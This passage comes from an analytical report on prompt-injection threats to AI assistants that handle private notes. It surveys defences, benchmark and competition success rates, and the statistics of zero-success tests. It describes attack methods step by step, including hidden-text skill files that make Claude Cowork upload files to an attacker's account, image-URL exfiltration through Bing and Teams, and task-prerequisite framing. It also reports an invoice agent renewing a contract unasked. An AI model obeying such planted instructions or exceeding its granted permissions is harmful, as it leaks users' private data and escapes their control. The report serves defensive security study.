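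DualView extends the labels to the user's files and other places the agent reads and writes. The agent sees a symbol in place of untrusted text, even after saving and reopening it. The user and other programs see the original words, so the owner could read the clipped article as usual. Kim and colleagues report that DualView blocked every attack in their tests, including those that returned through saved files, and completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent. They built it as a plug-in for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, which suggests that a note program could add something similar without training a new model.

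If the software keeps every label, the trusted share of the collection shrinks as the assistant writes. As calculated earlier, about 76% of summaries of five random notes would include outside text, so only about 24% (0.75^5) would be trusted. That percentage falls as summaries draw on more notes.

| Notes in the summary | Chance that the summary stays trusted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 24% |
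| 10 | 6% |

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 summaries of five random notes each and saves them in the collection. About 237 of them would be trusted, and the trusted share of the collection would fall from 75% to 65%. If it then wrote another 1,000 from the enlarged collection, only about 114 would be trusted, and the share would fall to 56%. In practice, the decline would vary by topic. Summaries of the owner's diary might all be trusted, while almost none of those about renting would be.

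The rule is deliberately cautious, so a summary counts as untrusted if the assistant read the clipped article, even if it used nothing from it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by other researchers that marks fewer answers as untrusted. It estimates which inputs influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone. If the article isn't one of them, the new answer can keep the trusted label.

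Labels that list a text's writers would help the owner more than labels that only mark it "untrusted". If the owner learned that an article contained a planted instruction, the program could use the labels to find every summary made from the article, even after the owner had deleted it.

### Building origin labels into the model

FIDES and DualView control what the planning model sees and does, but leave the model itself unchanged. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, propose changing the model so that it processes text differently according to where the text came from. Their software assigns each token to one of four rings:

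| Ring | Source of the token |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's instructions |
| 1 | The assistant's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user's request |
| 3 | Outside content, such as documents and web pages |

Role tags already mark similar divisions, but in the role-confusion experiments described earlier, writing style could outweigh a tag. A tag is a few tokens at the edge of a passage. Zhang, Huang and Gu instead add a learned signal for the ring to every token, so the whole passage carries its origin. They also change attention, the operation through which a model decides how much each token draws on the others. In a standard model, the attention score between tokens i and j depends only on their internal representations, h:

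a(i, j) = h(i) · h(j) / √d,

where d is the length of the representation. The new model adds a learned term b(r(i), r(j)), which depends on the two tokens' rings. Training makes this term strongly negative when the assistant's own tokens draw on ring 3, and leaves it near zero when they draw on the user's request.

If the term were −5, an invented value, an outside token's weight would fall by a factor of about 150 before the model rescales the weights. The weight would stay above zero, as it must for the assistant to summarise a document. The model must therefore learn to use the facts in outside text without following its commands. Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success rates near zero on four datasets, good resistance even to attackers who could inspect the model's parameters, and about the same usefulness as the original model. These results are promising, but they come from tests,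 and the modified model has no equivalent of the program code in FIDES, which refuses a forbidden tool call whatever the model writes.

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) claims a mathematical guarantee for an earlier design. The software gives each token a signed trust level and sets some attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding attention weights exactly zero. The theorem requires that trusted tokens draw nothing from less trusted ones. But the formula as printed stops a web page's tokens from drawing on the developer's instructions and lets more trusted tokens draw on the page, so it would not give the guarantee. Gupta reports no successful attacks in two sets totalling 346 prompts.

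A note program that used the four rings would have to decide which ring each stored note belongs in. If it put all 4,000 in ring 3, it would not need to know who wrote them, but the assistant would treat even instructions the owner had saved for it as mere information. If it put typed notes in a more trusted ring, it would again need an accurate record of where each note came from. The assistant's saved summaries are the hardest case because they are its own earlier output, which suggests ring 1, but many contain outside text. In ring 1, that text would have more authority than the user's request.

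### When a trusted author passes on an attack

All these systems assume the labels are correct. Zhang, Huang and Gu state that their attacker cannot control how the software assigns labels. In a private note collection, labels can be wrong even when the software works correctly.

Many notes have more than one author. The owner might type "Ask about the deposit" above a pasted email from the landlord. If the program labels the whole note as trusted, it trusts the email too, but labelling the note as untrusted would exclude the owner's reminder. FIDES can label the fields of structured data separately, such as the sender and body of an email, but a typical note is one block of text. The program would have to mark each passage when it was pasted and track its boundaries as the owner edited the note. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues,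 2026) points out that defences with guarantees rely on strict isolation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An owner who corrects a few words in the middle of the landlord's email mixes trusted and untrusted text in the same passage.

Honest people also add outside text under their own names. If a colleague copies a paragraph from a website into a shared page, the page's history lists the colleague as its author. The clipboard sometimes records where text came from, but a program that ignores this record will attribute the paragraph to the colleague alone. If the owner retypes a figure from an article, no software can detect the source. Retyping leaves out hidden text, and the owner would notice most planted instructions, but a false figure, such as a wrong notice period, would still be copied and then labeled as trusted.

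Stolen accounts cause a different error. Software usually identifies an author by account, so anyone who has a colleague's password can write as that colleague. Costa and colleagues suggest that a program could trust email sender addresses that mail servers have authenticated. This catches a forged address but not a message that a thief sends from the real account. Gupta's signatures would not help either, because they show only that nobody has altered a label since the software assigned it, and the software would have assigned the colleague's label to the thief's text.

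The risk grows with the number of trusted authors. If each of 20 colleagues had an independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a private collection with one author is much easier to protect than a team's shared folder. Labels that list each text's writers can limit the damage, because the program could use a colleague's text as information for a summary but follow instructions only in notes that the owner alone had written.

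A malicious insider can attack without stealing a password, because their text is correctly labelled as coming from a trusted person. Chang and colleagues say a system still needs a classifier that judges the text itself to handle insiders and mislabelled sources. They stress that a trusted source may contain harmful content, and that trusting it does not authorise every instruction in it. If a user asks for a summary of a colleague's email, a request for files in that email does not give the assistant a reason to send them.

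One of the six published attacks they examine came through a trusted source. It used a skill, a file of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The attacker took a genuine skill about security practices from a collection that OpenAI curates and added instructions, written in invisible characters, for Anthropic's Claude to run a command. A filter that recorded only where the skill was first published would have let the altered version through. A full record of edits could have revealed that someone else had changed it.

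There is little evidence of how often attacks succeed when the planted text comes from a trusted source. Chang and colleagues found that AgentDojo and another large benchmark do not specify whether the source is trusted, and they name DualView's benchmark as the first to focus on this question. They left that benchmark out of their experiments, so their results for CaMeL and the other defences include no success rate for trusted sources. If an attacker's text is labelled as trusted, a system like FIDES shows it directly to the planning model and allows the resulting actions. The attack's success then depends on whether the model follows the planted instructions.

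## Do current models ignore planted instructions anyway?

If models reliably refused planted instructions, a wrong label on the landlord's email would matter little. Some recent tests suggest that current models come close to doing so.

### Two tests in which every attack failed

Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, reads files and web pages and runs commands on the user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, software looks for planted instructions in the text that tools return, and a classifier checks each action before it runs. These checks replace the user's approval of each action.

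Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

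This could mean 720 attempts per model or 720 shared among the three, but the other results suggest 720 per model. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access, which match 42 and 137 successes out of 720. The Claude models without auto mode averaged 0.09%, which matches 2 successes out of 2,160, or 720 attempts for each of the three models. That 0.09% is better evidence about the models than the zero with auto mode on, because auto mode adds checks outside the model.

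The attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, so none had been adapted to the models in the results. The test also counted only harmful actions, so a planted instruction that made the assistant report a false notice period would probably have counted as a failed attack.

The other test was a public challenge, described in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant an email address and invited strangers to extract the contents of a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days, 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails. Some posed as administrators or auditors, and one claimed to be the assistant writing from the future. According to Willison, the total later reached about 6,000 attempts, and nobody obtained the secret.

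The conditions favoured the assistant. Its instructions named the file it had to protect, but the owner of 4,000 notes could hardly list everything an attacker might want. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails that looked suspicious, and around the 500th it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Most attackers also tried only once. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

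Developers also report progress in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's October safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, and reports that less than 1% of attacks carried over from a public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, citing the system card for Opus 5, called the model "our least prompt injectable model yet". Willison, who has warned about these attacks for years, agrees that training has made them much harder, and points to a short section on the subject in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card.

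VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6, described in an earlier system card, persistent attackers got through the company's defences more than half the time. The same model had not leaked its secret over 6,000 emails, so its security depends heavily on who is attacking and how long they keep trying.

### What zero successes show

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of no successes in n attempts is then (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value that makes this chance 5%:

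(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

When 720 independent attempts produce no successes, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 3/720, or 0.42%. If the rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

But the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. A model that recognises an attack once will probably recognise it again, so the other nine runs add less information than nine new attacks would. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would rise to 4.2%. In general, if ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of attempts is

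720 / (1 + 9ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 would give about 131 effective attempts and a bound of 2.3%. A test with no successes cannot be used to estimate the correlation, so the range from 0.42% to 4.2% is a fairer summary than either figure alone. Combining the three models would not lower the 4.2%, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

For the email challenge, the rule gives 0.05% if all 6,000 emails were independent, or 0.15% if we count each of the roughly 2,000 participants once. Even 0.15% may be too low, because the emails all went to one assistant that had earlier attacks in its memory and had started treating new emails as likely attacks.

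A low success rate per attempt also protects less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 0.42% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

These bounds apply only to attacks chosen in the same way as the ones in the test. Testers can't try every attack, since Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens. They also found that widely used benchmarks cover only some of the ways to construct an attack, and that attackers in one competition favoured methods these benchmarks rarely include.

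Yang and colleagues show that an attack's success can depend heavily on the method used. They tested two kinds of planted text on a chatbot running ChatGPT 5.3. The first is written as if the model had already finished the user's task, and it succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The second presents the user's request and the start of the web page as a worked example, so that the model continues the pattern with the attacker's task. It succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%). Someone who had tested only the first method would have calculated an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate.

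The second method requires the attacker to guess roughly what the user will ask. This would often be easy with a clipped article, since users commonly ask for a summary.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. They examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

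In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes wordings, tries them on the protected model, scores the results and uses the best wordings to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

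One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need. Their 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a random clipped article would succeed. It does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The study predates the models in the Trajectory Labs test, so it can't show how those models would have fared.

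### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved assistants that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

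In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the assistant would read, such as an email or a web page. The attack had to make the assistant do something harmful and usually hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes. The success rates included:

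| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Although only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so participants did not seem to be running out of weaknesses to find in the models.

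Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on others. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a note program uses could therefore develop an attack that works on the most resistant one, and it would have a good chance of working on the rest.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page usually has neither advantage. However, the bound holds only for attackers of similar skill. Most of the models also ran without the extra reasoning step that may help them resist.

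Newer models resist planted instructions better. When the researchers tried a set of successful attacks on other models, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of less than 1% for recent Gemini models continues this trend, although the later tests may have used different attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds until August 2026 and has since organised a large competition against assistants as companies deploy them.

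### The same model against a stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether these low rates meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a planted instruction asks for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. For example, the user books a tutoring session, and the planted text asks the assistant to record a blood pressure reading. To refuse, the model has to recognise that the request did not come from the user, because the action itself is not dangerous.

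The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposed a wording, saw how the target model responded and tried again. The agents shared notes and their best attempts with each other, and together they could make 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios had at least one successful attack.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
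|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows the limits of the rule of three. A tester using Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have seen no successes in 100 scenarios and calculated an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. (Another table in the paper gives that attacker a success rate of just under 1%.) Argon succeeded as the attacker against the same target in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34 with the full number.

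Argon was better at making the planted request look like something the user's task required, the same approach that had defeated prompt sandwiching. Kurakin and colleagues therefore expect attacks to improve as models become more capable.

These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a model might be more willing to record a blood pressure reading than to send out bank details. They also tried a version of their attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. With Google's defences on, it succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6, although this version used a different attacking model and only 25 attempts per scenario. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

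An attacker usually can't watch how someone else's note assistant responds, but they can test and revise planted instructions on their own account with the same model. The victim's assistant would then need to read only the final version.

### Text that appears to come from a trusted place

A model might obey a planted instruction more readily in a user's own notes than on a stranger's web page. The role-confusion experiments described earlier make this plausible, but they varied the text around a command, not where the assistant found it.

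Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful strategy in the competition was to imitate the model's own reasoning. Attempts that used it succeeded 4.3% of the time, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%. Participants chose their own strategies, so this one may have done better because more skilful people preferred it.

A much larger figure comes from coding assistants. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July study by Singh, Yang and Chen in which the attack arrived as an issue, a written request for a change to a software project. The assistant treats an issue as its assignment. Across 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. The owner of the notes would create a similar situation by asking the assistant to do everything on the letting agency's checklist.

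This result is far from the zero in Anthropic's test, but the two studies differed in their attacks and tasks as well as in where they put the text. Trust should therefore not be treated as the only reason for the difference.

Attackers can also forge the information a model uses to identify where text came from. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Data Injection*, reports that Choi and colleagues found that ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time in modern coding assistants. They also describe attacks that supply false data instead of a command. AI Agent Store (2026) gives forged file identifiers and imitation tool calls as examples, and notes that the researchers tested such attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In a note collection, a clipped page might contain a fake heading for a new note, making the attacker's next paragraph look like the owner's.

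The memory study described earlier measured the effect of a text's apparent source most directly. Marking outside text as untrusted protected GPT-5.5 far better than it protected DeepSeek, so the effect varies between models. None of these studies put the same instruction in both a user's own note and a stranger's page and compared how often an assistant obeyed it in each.

### Routine use or limits outside the model

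Anthropic considers the remaining risk low enough for everyday work. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". She and her colleague Thariq Shihipar said almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode. Shihipar later suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans.

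The case for this rests partly on Anthropic's finding that asking users to approve every action is far less effective. It does not depend on models being perfect. Anthropic states that auto mode relies on classifiers and does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly writes that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

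Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent evidence about planted instructions. He gives the example of a software package whose setup guide tells the assistant to download a second, malicious package before running some tests. Programmers follow setup guides all the time, and he doubts that any classifier could tell this one from a genuine one. He would rather run assistants without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

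Rehberger published a working attack on auto mode less than two weeks after the new default took effect. He got Claude Code, running Opus 5, to download and unpack an archive, then run code that loaded a malicious file from it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for three successes in five is wide, from about 15% to 95%, but even its lower end is well above the 4.2% bound from the Trajectory Labs test.

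The two results are compatible. In Rehberger's attack, Claude ran ordinary-looking code in a folder where the attacker had placed a trap. It did not follow malicious instructions from the website, so Willison agreed, after a reader's comment, that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

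According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger concludes that the real protection has to come from the operating system and limits on network access. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a case that did use planted instructions, in which researchers ran their own code on computers where assistants were checking open-source software. The models included Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Måløy's Word worm also still worked with GPT-5.6 in July.

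Developers and researchers largely have different attackers in mind. The recent tests are reassuring about instructions that the owner of the 4,000 notes clips by accident. In the earlier illustration, where the model obeys 3.9% of the time, the chance of an effect within a year was 1 in 2,700. At 0.42%, the chance is about 1 in 25,000.

If an attacker targets an owner who is almost certain to save the false lease and ask about it, the attack's chance of success is roughly the chance that the model obeys multiplied by the chance that obeying can have an effect. Using the 34% from the strongest attack on Gemini 4 Argon and the same assumed 50% for an effect gives 17%. The real figure is probably lower because that experiment used harmless goals and no outside defences, but even if the model obeyed only a tenth as often, the chance would be nearly 2%.

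## How much protection comes from limiting what the assistant may do?

Training makes the model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but even a 2% chance that an attack succeeds is too high for many owners if a stranger would then receive their private notes. The owner or developer can withhold permissions to limit what the model can do when it does obey. This works equally well against a prank and a skilled attacker.

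Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, applies it to both the actions an agent can take and the resources it can reach. The aim is to reduce the "blast radius", the harm that remains possible when something goes wrong.

A permission can be too broad even when each part of it looks reasonable. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes a company's invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends tying the permission to the task, so that the agent can pay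 routine invoices but must ask before making a new commitment.

When the owner of the 4,000 notes asks when the lease ends, the assistant needs to read a few notes about renting and display text. It doesn't need the medical letters, the web or the power to edit. If 40 notes concern renting and the software lets the assistant open only those, an attacker who completely controls the assistant can reach 1% of the collection. But someone has to grant the right access for each task. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting permissions for one task and revoking them afterwards is poorly suited to recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

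### Two rules about combinations

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Under Willison's lethal trifecta, an assistant is open to data theft if it can read private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data. A single tool can supply all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that could read public comments from strangers, open private projects, and publish proposed changes containing what it had found in those projects.

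Willison advises avoiding the combination altogether instead of relying on a filter. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on the trifecta. Meta advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

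- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human supervision or another reliable check. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes because his own rule covers only data theft.

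The two rules can give different results for the same assistant. Suppose the assistant can read and edit all 4,000 notes but runs on a computer with no network connection. It satisfies Willison's rule because no data can leave, but it violates Meta's rule because an instruction in a clipped article could make it overwrite the 3,000 typed notes.

Both rules accept limiting an assistant's input as a valid protection. Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply. The assistant could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The notes-only assistant uses the first method, limiting what it reads, and it complies as long as the notes contain no untrusted text.

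### Which element is easiest to keep out?

Untrusted text is the hardest of the three to keep out of a note collection. One careless paste brings it back, and nothing alerts the owner because the software behaves as it did before. The owner has to avoid this mistake every day for years. Filtering by author, discussed earlier, would keep untrusted text out more reliably but would block a quarter of the collection.

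An assistant for private notes needs some private data, but the owner can limit which data it reads. For example, an assistant that searches the web could have access to recipes and travel articles, while bank statements stay in a folder that no assistant can open. File permissions can enforce this division, but they don't protect a statement that the owner saves in the wrong folder. Passwords are easier to separate because an assistant rarely needs to read them. In May 2026 Willison quoted Anthropic's observation that nobody can steal credentials through a sandbox, a closed area where the agent runs, if the credentials never enter it.

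The software determines which outbound channels an assistant has and what it can change, so a developer can list the assistant's tools, remove one and test that the assistant can no longer use it. Vendors have usually chosen this approach. In June 2025, Willison listed 17 AI products and connectors that researchers had shown could leak data. He wrote that the vendors had fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left.

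Finding every channel is difficult because the possibilities are, in Willison's words, "almost limitless". OpenAI warns in its guide that a connector that can only read today may gain the ability to write after an update, and recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately. Going from four tools to ten raises the number of pairs to test from six to 45, which is a practical reason to remove tools the owner rarely uses.

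Even so, it is easier to confirm that an assistant lacks a tool than to check 1,000 outside notes for an unknown malicious sentence. Closing the outbound channels is therefore the better way to prevent theft, with limited input as an additional precaution.

An assistant can also have different permissions at different stages of a task. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If the owner wants to compare their lease with current law, the assistant could search for the law first, and the software could then disconnect the web tool before the assistant retrieves the lease. A planted instruction from a web page might still distort the comparison, but it could not make the assistant send the lease to anyone. The reverse order would be unsafe because the lease would already be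 in the context when the assistant contacted outside websites.

### Harm that needs only two elements

Meta's original diagram labeled combining untrusted input with the power to change state as "safe". Willison, posting online as simonw (2025), objected that this pair can cause harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He added that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta later changed the label to "lower risk".

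Meta's definitions provide a partial answer. Property B includes sensitive systems, so an agent without it should be working somewhere that contains nothing important, such as a test environment. But the developer must then decide in advance what is important. Even a seemingly harmless shopping list can be, because an assistant that fills it from web recipes could add an ingredient that someone in the household is allergic to.

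An assistant with access to untrusted text and private data can also cause harm without any power to act. The answer-only assistant that gives a tenant a false notice period satisfies both rules. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That is reasonable compared with the theft of a company's records, but a tenant who relies on the false answer and gives notice a month late may owe another month's rent.

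Meta also warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security principles. In the earlier example of the 40 renting notes, an assistant that answers in plain text complies with the Rule of Two whether it can read 40 notes or 4,000, but least privilege would limit it to 40.

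### What OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode shows what users give up when outbound channels are closed. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, at first for organisations, including ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). OpenAI later made it available on all plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, describes the current restrictions.

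| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | Results may be missing or out of date |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve them from the web | The user may have to find pictures elsewhere |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | ChatGPT cannot carry out these longer tasks |
| Code made in Canvas, an editor inside ChatGPT | The user cannot give it network access | Code that needs live data won't work |
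| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them | The user must upload each file |

Stored pages make theft harder because ChatGPT doesn't have to contact the website. If a planted instruction makes ChatGPT put private data into a web address, the request never reaches the attacker's server. The limits on images block the method that the attackers used in the NotebookLM and Gemini Enterprise demonstrations.

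Lockdown Mode does not keep planted instructions out of the context. OpenAI states that a stored web page or an uploaded file could contain one, and that it could still affect the assistant's behaviour or the accuracy of its answer. The landlord's altered PDF would therefore still produce a false notice period.

OpenAI's claims about data theft have limits too. Privacy Guides quotes a February description in which the setting works by "deterministically preventing" network requests that could carry data to an attacker. The current help page says the setting substantially reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee protection, and lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as possible ways around it. The two descriptions can both be true, because software can completely block one channel while another stays open. The help page gives no test results, so users can't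 tell how much risk remains.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or the sharing of conversations, and it doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user can switch it off for a single chat. If ChatGPT saved a false memory while the mode was on, that memory could affect a later chat with the mode off, where more tools are available.

For organisations that connect other apps, OpenAI ranks actions partly by who can see the result. It advises against letting ChatGPT write in an app, even a trusted one, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see what it writes. This advice would have applied to the Google Calendar attack, in which the stolen summary stayed inside the calendar. Following it requires more of an administrator than keeping a list of trusted apps does.

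### When data leaves through an approved destination

Blocking all outside connections makes many products useless, so developers often allow a few destinations. A list of approved destinations has the same weakness as a list of approved sources. Attackers may be able to read data sent to an approved destination, just as they may be able to write text that comes from an approved source.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for everyday office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can contact only a short list of internet domains. Two days after its release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed a way to steal files through one of them:

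1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file that appears to be a skill but contains a planted instruction in white 1-point type.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. The instruction makes Cowork upload the largest available file to Anthropic's own servers, using an access key that belongs to the attacker.
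5. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

The file in the demonstration was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval, and the network control allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and in another test stole data through the same channel with the more resistant Opus 4.5. In a January post, Willison called the method a creative workaround, but PromptArmor writes that Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that Anthropic acknowledged the problem but allegedly never fixed it.

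Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later confirmed how the attack worked. The company had thought of its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing the domain had also allowed every function available there, including uploads to anyone's account. To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a program inside the virtual machine that checks each request to Anthropic's servers. The program accepts only requests with the access token issued to that machine, so it rejects the attacker's key, which would send the data to the attacker's account.

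An approved service can also pass data on. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* describes an attack on Copilot, which could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received. The attacker could send data to Bing and have Bing forward it. Copilot also had a safeguard that turned dangerous output into plain text, but it acted only after Copilot had finished writing the answer, when the browser had already requested the image.

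### A message to the user that leaks files

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a similar assistant for office work, treated its own user as a safe recipient. Microsoft's documentation states that the assistant asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. However, in May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the assistant sent messages to its user without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

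The attack again started with a planted instruction in a skill file. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Copilot Cowork collected links that let anyone who has them download the user's files without logging in. It put the links into the addresses of outside images and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

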